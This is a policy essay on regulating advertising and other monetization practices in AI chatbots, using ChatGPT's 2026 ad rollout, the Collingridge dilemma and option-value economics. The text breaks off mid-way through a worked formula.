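# When to regulate AI monetization practices under uncertainty about harms

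## How AI chatbots make money from advertising

An AI chatbot is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks in conversation. Running one for hundreds of millions of people is expensive, and most users pay nothing. At first, companies covered part of the cost with subscriptions and fees from businesses that build products on their models. In February 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, also began selling advertising, and by late October it was offering ads in 89 countries.

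Governments can regulate chatbot advertising now, while the business is young and there is little evidence about harm, or they can wait for better evidence and risk finding the business much harder to change. They face the same choice with any *monetization practice*, meaning a way an AI company earns money from its users' activity, such as selling ads or taking a cut of purchases. An ordinary subscription raises fewer worries because the user is the one paying. With advertising, a third party pays, and it may want something from the conversation that the user does not.

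### Five practices

"Ads in chatbots" covers at least five practices, and they could do quite different kinds of harm.

ChatGPT's ads are *sponsored placements*, paid items that appear beside or below an answer and stay separate from it. Snyder, in *Advertising in AI Chatbots*, reproduced several from May 2026. Under an answer about the best self-driving cars of 2026 came a Volkswagen ad, marked as sponsored, with a line stating that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. A question about sights in Washington brought up a Hilton ad in the same position. (Jason Snyder is privacy counsel at the NAI, an association of digital advertising companies, so this is the industry's own account, though not an uncritical one.)

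*In-answer promotion* is paid influence on what the chatbot itself says or recommends. In the car example, Volkswagen would pay to move up the list of recommended cars, and there would be no box underneath. Paid influence could also happen less visibly, during training. A letter to OpenAI from the Office of Senator Markey (2026) describes how an advertiser might pay a developer to train its chatbot more heavily on certain commercial content, which would tilt the answers toward some products without users being able to tell. Edward Markey, a US senator, raised this as a possibility, not as something a company had done. It would be hard to police because the influence would run through the whole model, with no separate item to label.

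A company can also use conversations to target ads elsewhere. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use what people say to its chatbot to personalize the ads they see on Facebook and Instagram. Someone who asks the chatbot about hiking trails might then see ads for hiking boots on Instagram, even though the chat contained no ads. Snyder distinguishes matching an ad to the topic of the current conversation, which resembles ordinary search advertising, from building a lasting profile of the user that is used across services.

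Chatbot owners can also earn *sales commissions*. For example, a user asks for a good tent and buys the one the chatbot suggested, and the shop pays the chatbot's owner a share of the price. OpenAI tried something similar with an instant checkout, which let people buy within a chat and charged the merchant a small fee on each sale. It ended the experiment in March 2026, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI gains 2 Latin American markets for ChatGPT ads reaching 9 total*. Commissions are easy to overlook because nothing on the screen has to look like an ad. Snyder thinks a recommendation based on an undisclosed payment is more than an unlabeled ad, because it distorts the guidance the user came for.

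The last practice is designing for longer use. When advertisers pay for each view, a longer conversation gives the company more places to show an ad. For example, a company might make its chatbot end every answer with a tempting follow-up question because it has found that such questions keep people typing. OpenAI says it does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT. According to its *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), most ad campaigns by August charged for clicks or aimed at outcomes such as purchases. This gives the company less reason to prolong a chat for its own sake, but more reason to care whether the user buys.

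Real products do not always fit one of these categories. OpenAI has started testing "branded AI representatives" with a few US marketers, according to The News International's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to more countries* (2026). When a user talks to a company's own agent inside ChatGPT, the entire conversation is promotional, though ChatGPT's own answers may be unaffected. It is unclear whether a rule for sponsored placements would cover such conversations.

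### The launch in ChatGPT

OpenAI was publicly reluctant to adopt advertising. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling" in 2024. *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, presents that remark alongside internal projections, obtained by the news site The Information, of a $14 billion loss by the end of 2026. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, gave a different reason for the ads at Davos in January, saying that the company's mission was "not for the benefit of humanity who can pay", in a talk that Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as 'Strong Business Model'* (2026) covered. The two explanations are compatible, since OpenAI needs ads or another source of money to cover the cost of free users.

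The announcement came on 16 January 2026. In OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) the company set out five principles:

- Mission alignment: advertising must serve the aim of making AI more widely available.
- Answer independence: ads do not influence answers, and they are always separate and clearly labeled.
- Conversation privacy: advertisers do not see chats, and OpenAI never sells user data to them.
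- Choice and control: users can turn off personalization and clear the data behind their ads, and OpenAI will always offer some way to avoid ads, including a paid plan without them.
- Long-term value: OpenAI does not optimize for time spent, and it puts user trust ahead of revenue.

OpenAI set more concrete terms for its first test. Ads would appear at the bottom of answers. OpenAI would show no ads to users who said they were under 18 or whom it predicted to be, and no ads near sensitive or regulated topics "like health, mental health or politics".

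OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February. At first, only logged-in adults saw them, and only on the Free plan and Go, a subscription that costs $8 a month. The more expensive plans had no ads, nor did the business and education plans. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), Free users could turn down ads in exchange for fewer free messages a day, and others could upgrade to avoid them. By May, US advertisers could also reach logged-out users, according to Digiday's *‘Expand thoughtfully’*. OpenAI has less information for estimating the age of someone without an account.

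At first only large brands could advertise on ChatGPT. OpenAI asked for $60 per thousand views and a minimum commitment of $200,000, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT ads finally leave the US*. In May it opened a self-service tool, the Ads Manager, and small businesses began advertising too.

To choose an ad, ChatGPT's ad system first turns the context of the conversation into search queries and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and uses them to find ads that might fit. A language model then interprets the chat and nominates candidates. These steps run separately from the system that writes the reply, so a fault in the ad service does not delay the answer, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) explained. Advertisers also compete in an auction as part of the process, according to Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's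 LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026).

That design supports the principle of answer independence for any single reply, but it doesn't affect how OpenAI trains the model, which is where Markey saw the less visible kind of influence.

Besides the current chat, the ad system can use past chats, stored memories and earlier clicks on ads, depending on the country and the user's settings. Advertisers receive only totals, such as the number of views. PPC Land described a feature that lets an advertiser upload customers' email addresses and phone numbers to include those people in an ad's audience or exclude them from it, if at least 25,000 of them match ChatGPT users.

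### Scale by December 2026

ChatGPT's advertising business grew quickly. Six weeks after launch, it was bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $100 million a year and had over 600 advertisers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Advertising to More Markets After US Pilot*. The annual rate passed $1 billion in late August, when ads arrived in 31 European countries. By 21 October, more than 1.2 billion people were using ChatGPT each week and over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The advertiser figure counts everyone who has ever run a campaign, so the number active at any one time must be lower.

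Sources disagree about how many countries have ChatGPT ads. OpenAI gives 89, while The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gives 83, up from 63 in September. OpenAI's figure is more likely to be right, because adding 26 countries to 63 makes 89. Rijo's (2026) *OpenAI's David Dugan says ChatGPT ads passed a $1bn run rate* also gives 63 countries on 24 September.

The latest revenue figure is from early December, when Friar said that OpenAI's ad business was running at $3 billion a year after Cyber Monday (30 November), up from $2 billion before the holidays. Both are annualized rates, meaning that OpenAI scaled up revenue from a short period to twelve months. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) cautions that the higher rate may reflect a seasonal peak, so $2 billion is the safer estimate. Advertising is still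 a small part of OpenAI's business, since the company has projected total revenue of about $35 billion for 2026. Spread over 1.2 billion weekly users, $2 billion comes to about $1.70 per person per year. The figure must be higher for people who see ads, since some users have ad-free plans or live where OpenAI sells no ads, but it is probably still far below the $96 that a year of Go costs in the United States.

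### What other companies do

Microsoft had shown ads in its chatbot, now Copilot, since 2023, although Markey called OpenAI's plan the first by a major AI company to put ads into a chatbot. Google was already selling ads around the AI-written summaries in its search engine. Both companies were earning billions from "AI-powered ad placements" when OpenAI made its announcement, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT opens ads to 700M users* (2026), but that phrase covers much more than chatbots. In January 2026 it was unclear whether Google would also put ads in its chatbot, Gemini. The trade magazine Adweek had reported that Google was telling advertisers to expect ads there during the year, but Google denied it.

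Meta uses chatbot conversations to target ads on its social networks. In August 2025, Elon Musk told advertisers that they would be able to pay to appear in suggestions from Grok, xAI's chatbot. This would come close to in-answer promotion if payment changed what Grok recommended. Anthropic, by contrast, rejected ads in its chatbot Claude in February 2026 and ran a Super Bowl campaign that presented advertising as a threat to honest conversation. But being ad-free is a selling point, and OpenAI's history suggests that a company can drop it when its finances change.

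### Suspected harms

Senator Markey wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic on 22 January, eighteen days before the first ChatGPT ad ran, so the concerns he listed were predictions. Researchers have since begun to test some of them in experiments and audits, but the list remains a good guide to what people fear.

One concern is that ads will deceive users who do not recognize them as ads. Clear labels reduce this risk but do not remove it. Snyder noticed that the Volkswagen ad linked to an explanation of ads and personalization, while the Hilton ad did not. Users learn less from a disclosure they see only some of the time.

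Another worry is that ads could manipulate people at vulnerable moments. Some people treat a chatbot as a companion, and Markey argued that a company could exploit that attachment by making a promotion feel like a friend's advice, or by offering a product when the user is distressed. OpenAI's June 2026 ad policy barred ads from "emotionally reliant contexts" and conversations about health. Snyder objected that such terms need clearer definitions because so much depends on them.

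Advertising in chatbots raises privacy concerns because people tell chatbots things they would not type into a search engine. Markey objected that OpenAI had not explained how it would keep ads out of sensitive conversations, and asked what would happen after those conversations even if it did. A person in a crisis might see no ads while chatting but see ads based on that chat the following week. The January announcement did not settle this issue. Keeping chats from advertisers does not settle it either, because OpenAI itself chooses the ads.

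Users may also get worse advice, mainly when chatbots use in-answer promotion or earn commissions, because money could then change which product the chatbot names. This would do the most harm when users ask about loans or medicines, because they often cannot tell good advice from bad, even afterwards.

The remaining concern is unequal exposure. Markey warned that profiling could lead to discrimination, and how much advertising people see also depends on their plan. According to DeepLearning.AI's *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in October 2025, of whom a reported 35 million, fewer than one in twenty, subscribed to Plus or Pro. If ads do harm, nearly all of it will fall on people who cannot or will not pay about $20 a month. As Friar argues, these people also gain most from free access, so any estimate of the harm has to include what they would lose if the ads went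 away.

These harms come from different practices, so a rule that addresses one may not address another. For example, a labeling rule helps against deception, but it doesn't stop a company from carrying a user's profile over from a chatbot to Instagram.

### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

People can mean several things when they say that nobody knows how harmful chatbot advertising is. The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty in 1921, and later writers on technology added ignorance as a third category.

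Under *risk*, people know the possible outcomes and the odds of each. OpenAI's age check comes close to this, because the company can run its age predictor on accounts whose owners' ages it already knows and count the mistakes. If the predictor missed 3 minors in every 100 (an invented figure), about 30,000 of a million minors with accounts would be eligible to see ads. A regulator could set a limit on that error rate and check whether the company met it.

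Under *uncertainty*, people can name the outcome but have no sound basis for the odds. For example, a lonely user who confides in ChatGPT every evening might see a labeled ad for a costly wellness course, take it as the chatbot's own suggestion, buy the course and regret it. Markey described this harm, but how often it happens and whether a label prevents it depend on how people behave in a setting that hardly existed before 2026. Experts may offer estimates, but these will differ widely, and nobody has a long record to check them against.

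Under *ignorance*, people do not know what the possible outcomes are. No one can give a true example in advance, but people can say where a surprise might come from. OpenAI wrote in August that it would explore "more native" ways for businesses to deal with consumers in ChatGPT. If people spend ten years asking sellers' agents for help with their purchases, how they judge advice may change in ways that no senator has listed.

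A single practice can involve all of these. OpenAI can measure the risk that a minor gets past the age check. Whether seeing the ads harms that minor is uncertain, and growing up with such ads may have effects that nobody has thought to look for.

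## The Collingridge dilemma and its premises

In 1980 David Collingridge, a researcher at Aston University in England, published *The Social Control of Technology*. The book argued that societies tend to miss the right moment to regulate a new technology. That argument, now known as the *Collingridge dilemma*, has four premises:

1. While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply and quickly.
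2. At that stage, nobody knows enough about its harmful social effects to justify controlling it.
3. Those effects become clear only after many people use it.
4. By then so much depends on the technology that controlling it is costly and slow.

Collingridge concluded that a technology is easy to control only while there is too little reason to control it, and that by the time the reason is clear, control is hard. Premises 2 and 3 make up the *information problem*, and premise 4 is the *power problem*. The argument also needs premise 1, because if a technology were hard to change from the start, there would be no early opportunity to control it.

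"Costly and slow" are Collingridge's own words, quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018). Others have stated the claim more strongly. For example, the physicist Richard Jones wrote in *Responsible innovation and irresponsible stagnation* that the dilemma means that by the time people understand a mature technology, it is too late to change it.

One of Collingridge's cases was electricity supply. Planners worry about shortages, so they forecast demand generously and build large power stations. Consumers respond to the plentiful supply by using more electricity. The forecast comes true, which seems to justify building the next station. Collingridge called this the *hedging circle*. Planners think of a mistake as failing to meet the forecast, so energy efficiency and small local generators look like risky alternatives. If people later find a serious problem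 with the large stations, homes and factories will already depend on them.

### How it differs from related ideas

The *pacing problem* is that technology changes faster than the law. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) treats this problem and Collingridge's dilemma as separate difficulties, with slow lawmaking making the dilemma worse. Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst who favors light regulation, argued in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) that the dilemma simply restates the pacing problem, with more emphasis on social causes and an implied preference for early control. Treating the two as separate is more plausible, because a parliament that could pass laws overnight would have no pacing problem but would still not know which law to pass, and a technology that did not change for fifty years could still become very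 hard to give up.

*Path dependence* means that earlier choices narrow later ones. For example, the side of the road a country drives on is path-dependent because switching would be expensive, but driving on the left has not turned out to have hidden harms. Path dependence therefore resembles the power problem but includes nothing like the information problem.

The *precautionary principle* is advice about what to do under uncertainty, while the dilemma only describes a difficulty. In the strong version that Thierer criticizes, developers must prove an innovation harmless before introducing it. The Rio Declaration of 1992 contains a weaker version, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection against serious or irreversible damage. Someone could accept the dilemma and reject both versions, for example by deciding to wait and accepting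 that control will be harder later.

### Collingridge's remedy

Collingridge did not think the dilemma was hopeless, and he proposed several ways to deal with it. Genus and Stirling looked at how he is used in research on *responsible innovation*, a field that studies how to steer science and technology toward public goals. They found that researchers often cite the dilemma but rarely engage with the rest of his work. Some do take up his idea that decisions should be correctable, but they neglect most of his other proposals. (This is a critical reading of one field, with no count of how many papers make the omission.)

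Collingridge's remedy assumes that people will make mistakes. He took from the philosopher Karl Popper the view that knowledge grows by finding errors, and from the political scientist Charles Lindblom a preference for small steps. If mistakes are unavoidable, a good forecast matters less than what happens when the forecast is wrong. Before committing to a technology, people should ask how soon they would discover a mistake and how much it would cost to correct, which Collingridge called the *control cost*. When nobody knows the control cost in advance, he preferred options with low fixed costs, because people lose less money if they have to abandon them.

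Suppose a town can build one large power station or add twenty small generators one at a time. If demand turns out to be half the forecast, the town can stop after ten generators, whereas a large station would sit half idle for decades. If the forecast had been right, the large station might have produced cheaper electricity. Collingridge knew that flexibility could mean giving up economies of scale, and he thought it was often worth that loss.

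Collingridge also listed warning signs of an inflexible technology: long lead times, large units, high capital costs and dependence on specialized infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, high-rise housing, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle. Institutions can also make correction harder. Companies competing to improve the same product may stop looking for alternatives, and experts can protect a favored technology from criticism.

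*The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes two ways out of the dilemma: keeping regulation flexible, or predicting early how a technology might develop. Flexible regulation is close to Collingridge's own view, but he put less faith in prediction and thought people could learn more from similar past decisions.

Collingridge's remedy has weaknesses. Liebert and Schmidt warn in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) that people who took his criteria seriously might stop developing new technologies altogether. Genus and Stirling add that small steps fit poorly with problems like climate change, which seem to need large and rapid changes. They also point out that Collingridge never explained how to decide who is affected by a technology, or how those people could gain influence over powerful companies.

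Collingridge's reasoning also applies to regulation. A rule may turn out to be wrong, so a government that follows his advice should ask how it would find out and how easily it could repeal the rule.

### Whether harms can be known early

The information problem is weaker than Collingridge's wording suggests, because a new technology can do harm in a familiar way. For example, a factory making a new product may release a gas whose effect on the lungs doctors already know well. Edward Parson, a professor of environmental law, argues in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that most of the big successes in managing environmental and health risks over the previous forty years were of this type.

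Sometimes a technology's harm is clear from its purpose. In 1995 countries agreed on a treaty against laser weapons designed to blind people, before any army had used them in battle. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, counts this among the more successful bans, although countries have since developed lasers that dazzle people or blind equipment.

Disguised advertising is also much older than chatbots, so governments do not have to wait to learn that some people will mistake it for honest advice. But Parson also found that harms are hardest to foresee when they depend on how people change their behavior. His examples include the effect of smartphones on driving and on teenagers' social lives. Several feared harms of chatbot advertising are of this kind, such as the exploitation of people who treat a chatbot as a friend.

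Experiments can provide some of the missing evidence. Researchers could ask a thousand people to plan a holiday with a chatbot, let a sponsor influence the recommendations for half of them, and compare the hotels the two groups choose. This would show within days whether people notice the influence and whether it changes their choices. It would reveal much less about how such influence affects someone who has relied on the same chatbot for ten years.

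Company documents can help too. OpenAI can check whether people click on more ads after long personal conversations, but outsiders cannot. If a company has done such an analysis, the regulator is ignorant partly because it lacks access to the results. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) criticizes Collingridge's dilemma for identifying a problem of timing without explaining why people lack the knowledge. It argues that the knowledge is scattered, so no single person has enough of it to act. A legal power to demand documents would overcome secrecy, but someone would still have to combine the information, and the documents would reveal nothing about harms the company never studied.

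Leaded petrol shows that early knowledge of a harm does not always lead to early regulation. People had known since Roman times that lead damages the nervous system. Workers died at several plants that made the petrol additive, and scientists urged the US government to investigate the public health risk, according to the BBC's *Why did we use leaded petrol for so long?*. At a one-day hearing in 1925, many experts warned that leaded petrol would probably harm health, but the phase-out began only in the 1970s, according to Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*.

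Later science was part of the reason. Collingridge studied the influence of the scientist Kehoe, the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings led to a mistaken threshold for safe exposure. Decades later, Herbert Needleman produced better evidence by measuring the lead in thousands of children's discarded milk teeth. The more exposed children scored four IQ points lower on average, according to Sutton's history in the magazine *Chemistry World*. When Needleman's results began to appear in 1979, the lead industry asked Congress to abandon or delay legislation.

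Governments therefore had a serious warning about fifty years before they acted, but they began to act before they had Needleman's measurements. Whether they "knew" of the harm in 1925 depends on how much proof they should have required. Collingridge wrote that people cannot know enough early on "to warrant controlling" a technology, but what counts as enough depends on the kind of control. The warnings of 1925 may not have justified a permanent ban, but they could have justified a pause for testing. The information problem is thus a weaker objection to a light rule than to a burdensome one.

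### Whether control gets harder with time

Late control is often slow, but it does happen. Parson points out that countries put millions of dirty cars on the road before they started cleaning them up. He thinks delay can even help regulators, because as the number of cars grows, it becomes harder to argue that their pollution is too small to matter, and research makes cleaner engines cheaper. He adds that late control counts as success only if the environment suffers no sudden or irreversible damage in the meantime.

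Collingridge regarded nuclear power as the clearest example of his dilemma, but Parson counts its safety record as a success. The only large commercial reactor accident in the United States, at Three Mile Island in 1979, exposed the public to so little radiation that the projected number of deaths is zero. Even Chernobyl, which Parson projects will cause about 4,000 early deaths from cancer, killed far fewer people than American coal plants did in a single year. Regulators could not calculate the risks well, but they had few plants to supervise, competent operators and broad political agreement that safety came first, so they required several layers of protection. This answers only part of Collingridge's worry, since a safe reactor can still be an expensive and inflexible investment, and Parson considers nuclear waste an unresolved risk.

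A closer comparison to advertising is Wonga, a British company that offered short-term loans online. Jones describes it as an innovation that was as much social as technical and that the authorities controlled only after the event. Wonga eventually agreed with the UK regulator to write off £220 million in loans to people who could not afford them. The regulator could still change an established business, but by then those people had taken on the debts.

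In some cases, late action may not work at all. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) compares AI to a pandemic, in which closing borders does the most good before the disease has spread. The case for intervening can therefore weaken over time, even as the evidence improves. Most chatbot advertising seems different. A rule that made ads easier to recognize would help users as much in its tenth year as in its first. The comparison fits better where a company has already used years of private conversations to build profiles and spread them across its services.

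The premise that early control is easy also has exceptions. Thierer writes about "evasive entrepreneurs", who use new technology to challenge existing laws. Sandberg reviewed many attempts to ban technologies and found that bans tend to work when the technology needs large, visible infrastructure, few people want it, and a single authority makes and enforces the decision. They tend to fail when people have strong incentives to get the technology and can develop it cheaply and out of sight. Chatbot advertising has features of both cases, because the main sellers are large and easy to find but have a strong incentive to continue. Sandberg also found that bans affect commercialization more than the technology itself, since businesses often avoid lawsuits and legal uncertainty.

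A practice can also be new while the company behind it is already powerful. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users before OpenAI sold its first ad there, so OpenAI could oppose an advertising rule with the resources of its whole business. Liebert and Schmidt note that Collingridge was not very specific about what "early" and "late" mean. That vagueness matters for chatbot advertising because 2026 is early for the practice but fairly late in OpenAI's growth.

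Ribeiro, Bengtsson and colleagues (2018) point out in *Introducing the dilemma of societal alignment* that the Collingridge dilemma is not strictly a dilemma, because governments have more than two options and these need not be equally bad. For instance, a government could introduce a modest rule early, study its effects and then tighten or repeal it.

### The objection from unforeseen benefits

Thierer and other critics of early regulation argue that it can deprive society of benefits nobody can foresee. People eventually notice many of the harms a product causes, but they never see the useful products that a rule prevented. A ban also stops people from learning what the banned practice would have done. If no chatbot may carry ads, nobody finds out how users would have responded to them or what the revenue would have paid for.

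Jones thinks the most powerful version comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Knowledge of what people need is spread across millions of individuals, and on this view only a market can combine it. Entrepreneurs should therefore try things out and let customers decide. Thierer adds that advocates of early control rarely explain in detail which rules they want.

Early rules can become entrenched too. Canada banned margarine from 1886 to 1949, largely because the dairy industry lobbied for it. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) notes that some early attempts to regulate cyberspace also went too far.

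But if nobody can foresee the benefits of a new practice, nobody can foresee all its harms either. This ignorance is a reason to keep the ability to correct mistakes, as Collingridge argues, but not by itself a reason to leave the practice unregulated. Thierer ends his essay by predicting that society will "muddle through", a phrase associated with Lindblom, whose work Collingridge built on. Both men favor trial and error, but they disagree about whether mistakes will stay correctable if governments leave new technologies alone.

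Jones accepts that markets gather information well but argues that they give more weight to people with more money, and that advertising creates some of the wants they satisfy. The market test is especially weak for chatbot ads because the advertisers pay. Users can put some pressure on companies by switching to a chatbot without ads, but they have no reason to switch if they never learn that a payment changed a recommendation.

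The objection is therefore strongest against a ban on all chatbot advertising, which could also remove the revenue that funds free access. It is much weaker against a requirement to label ads, since few unforeseen benefits could depend on users not recognizing ads.

### Whether the dilemma fits advertising

Collingridge mostly studied machines and large construction projects, while advertising is a business practice. OpenAI could stop showing ads in ChatGPT within a day, because its ad system is separate from the one that writes the answers. Ads are also quick and cheap to create, so chatbot advertising shows few of Collingridge's warning signs.

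It can still become entrenched. *Entrenchment* is the growth of revenue, habits, investments and political support that makes a practice costly to change. Liebert and Schmidt explain that, for Collingridge, it happens when technologies come to depend on one another. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* emphasizes money and the habits of users. For sponsored placements, entrenchment can take three forms:

- *Financial entrenchment* happens when a company relies on the revenue. At their pre-holiday rate, ads bring in only about 6% of OpenAI's projected revenue for 2026, so it could probably survive without them. If ads made up half its revenue and it had signed long contracts for data centers on that basis, a ban could threaten the company.
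- *Political entrenchment* happens when people outside the company start to defend the practice. A small shop that finds most of its customers through ChatGPT ads would have good reason to complain to its representative about a ban.
- *Habitual entrenchment* happens when users arrange their lives around the service. A student who has used a free chatbot for every assignment may prefer ads to a monthly fee, even if the ads sometimes mislead her.

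In-answer promotion can be harder to remove if a company has trained its model to favor certain products, because there would be no separate ad system to switch off and the company might have to retrain the model.

Collingridge's hedging circle could also appear in advertising. Suppose a company expects more free users and sells more ads to pay for them. The extra revenue improves the free service, which attracts more free users, and supporting them requires more ads. Cutting back on ads would then look reckless at every stage, because millions of people would lose something they rely on. Nobody has shown that this is happening at OpenAI, but a regulator could look for it by tracking how much of a company's revenue comes from ads and what spending depends on that money. The regulator would learn very little from the ads themselves, since a box under an answer could look the same in 2030 as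 in 2026 and be far harder to remove.

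## When acting now is worth more than waiting

Even if a government expects chatbot advertising to become harder to change, that may not be reason enough to regulate it now. Economists have studied choices between acting and waiting since the 1970s, mostly for forests and pollution. Some found that irreversible damage is a reason for caution, while others found that irreversible spending on a rule is a reason to wait. Chatbot advertising could involve both problems, because a profitable practice can continue after evidence shows it is harmful, and an unnecessary rule can stay in force for decades.

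### Option value

*Option value* is the worth of keeping a choice open until people know more. Arrow and Fisher introduced the idea to environmental economics in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), where they argued that uncertainty about environmental costs will often justify some restriction on the activity that causes them.

Suppose a town can clear a forest for farmland worth 10 in each of two periods. The standing forest is worth 6 in the first period. In the second, it is worth 30 if its plants contain a useful medicine, which has a 40% chance, and nothing otherwise. Clearing the forest now is worth 20, and keeping it for good is worth 18 on average (6 plus 40% of 30). If the town had to commit today, it should clear the forest.

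But the town can also keep the forest for one period, find out whether there is a medicine, and clear the land only if there is none. That plan is worth 24 on average: 6 in the first period, then a 40% chance of 30 and a 60% chance of 10. If the town clears the forest first, learning about the medicine afterwards is useless.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, set out the general form. Someone who learns first can pick the better option in each case, and on average this is at least as good as picking one option in advance. In symbols, for two options with uncertain values A and B:

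E[max(A, B)] ≥ max(E[A], E[B])

E is the average over the possible outcomes. For the second period of the forest example, the left side is 18 and the right side is 12, so learning adds 6 to the value of keeping the forest. Some economists use "option value" for a different quantity, the net advantage of waiting over committing now, which is 4 here (24 minus 20). *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) explains how the two are related.

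Acting now can be the better choice even when option value is positive. If farmland were worth 15 a period, clearing at once would bring in 30 and waiting only 27. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) stresses this point in reply to a critic who had confused the value of learning with the whole case for preservation. Option value may also be small next to other considerations. In a study of Costa Rican forests described in OECD's *Quasi-option value*, it justified some extra conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions, such as how to count the benefits to people in other countries.

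In advertising, letting a practice spread until nobody can stop it is like clearing the forest, and adopting an early rule is like keeping it. The argument then favors the early rule, but only if the government can lift it later, just as the town can still clear a forest it has kept.

### When the rule is hard to undo

A rule can also waste money that nobody can recover, as when a government makes power companies install filters for pollution that turns out to be harmless. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, studied the conflict between this risk, which is a reason to invest less in pollution control, and the risk of lasting pollution, which is a reason to emit less today.

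In *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, Pindyck (1998) calculated how much the second concern can matter. In one example, a government can permanently end emissions of 300,000 tons a year for $2 billion. Each ton in the environment does $20 of harm a year, and the pollutant disappears at 2% a year. If the harm per ton were certain to stay constant, Pindyck's formula would justify the policy at any harm above $16, so the government should act. If the harm instead changes unpredictably, with typical swings of 20% a year, the threshold doubles to $32 and the government should wait. With swings of 40%, the threshold rises to about $60.

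Waiting gains value here because the two possible mistakes have different consequences. If the harm falls after the government has acted, the government can't recover the $2 billion. If the harm rises while the government waits, it can still act, but pollution will have built up in the meantime.

This result depends on the policy being irreversible. Pindyck thought that environmental policy often is, but conceded that treating all its costs as unrecoverable might be extreme. Economists reach different conclusions even when both the pollution and the spending are hard to reverse. Saphores and Carr found that large enough uncertainty about the environment is a reason to cut emissions immediately. The length of a policy matters too. *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation*, a model of climate policy, suggested that a temporary carbon tax may be better than a permanent one because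 it leaves more flexibility.

Rules for chatbot ads would probably waste less money than rules for power stations, since a company can add or remove a label with little new equipment. Even a ban might not destroy much, because OpenAI expanded its ads from a first test to 89 countries in under nine months and could presumably rebuild the business fairly quickly. Politics may be the greater obstacle to reversing a rule. Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Regulatory real options*, which applies option value to regulation itself, notes that governments rarely repeal rules. Even a cheap rule can become expensive if it stays in force for twenty years.

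### A model of gradual adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies similar reasoning to AI. In its model, every sector starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which the paper calls a "disaster". If that happens, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely.

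A sector should adopt the new technology once the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss. That loss depends on how likely a disaster is to happen soon, how likely the sector is to be stuck with the technology, and how much it would lose if it were stuck. Sectors with little to lose should therefore adopt first, and the others should follow as disaster comes to seem less likely.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, the chance of a disaster starts at 20%. If one does occur, it takes 20 years to arrive on average and causes damage worth one to five times what a sector produces with the new technology. Half of the sectors using the technology cannot switch back to the old one. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance of one falls to about 8% under their formula. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, against 2% for the old one, full adoption should take about 40 years. If it improves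 by 3.8% a year, adoption should take almost 60.

In the model, a better technology should spread more slowly for two reasons. The model assumes that a more capable technology does more damage when misused, and rapid growth makes the loss from a short delay smaller relative to the gains still to come. This result holds only when the damage would exceed the technology's output. In sectors with smaller damages, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

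In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, private companies adopt a new technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. They give the example of AI-made disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies. One remedy is a tax on each sector equal to the expected damage its companies ignore. Because a regulator may not know enough to set so many taxes, Acemoglu and Lensman also consider what they call a *regulatory sandbox*, which lets low-damage sectors use the technology freely but makes high-damage sectors wait until a set date.

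The figures of 40 and 60 years don't apply to advertising. Acemoglu and Lensman based the 20% on a survey of AI experts about existential risk, doubling the survey's figure to include lesser misuses, and they describe the work as a first attempt. The sandbox is easier to apply to advertising. A government could allow ads next to answers about hotels while delaying them in conversations about medicines. OpenAI already keeps ads away from health topics, but it can change that policy at any time.

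### A test for acting early

A short calculation can combine the irreversibility of a practice with that of a rule. It is only an illustration with invented numbers, and it comes from none of these papers. A government has to decide whether to ban a practice now or wait one period until it learns the truth. The calculation uses six quantities:

- *p* is the probability that the practice is harmful.
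- *h* is what society loses in each period if the practice is harmful and continues, after subtracting any benefits.
- *b* is what society gains in each period if the practice is harmless and continues.
- *T* is the number of periods that follow once the government knows the truth.
- *s* is the chance that a later rule succeeds in stopping a harmful practice.
- *r* is the chance that the government repeals an early rule that turns out to be needless.

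Suppose first that the practice is harmful. If the government waits, society loses h in the first period. The government then tries to stop the practice and fails with probability 1 − s, in which case society loses h in each of the T remaining periods. The expected loss from waiting is h·[1 + (1 − s)T], and an early rule would have prevented all of it.

Now suppose the practice is harmless. If regulators act early, society loses b in the first period. The rule stays in force anyway with probability 1 − r, and society then loses b in each of T more periods. The expected loss from acting early is b·[1 + (1 − r)T].

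The government does not know which case it is in, so it should weight each cost by its probability and act now if:

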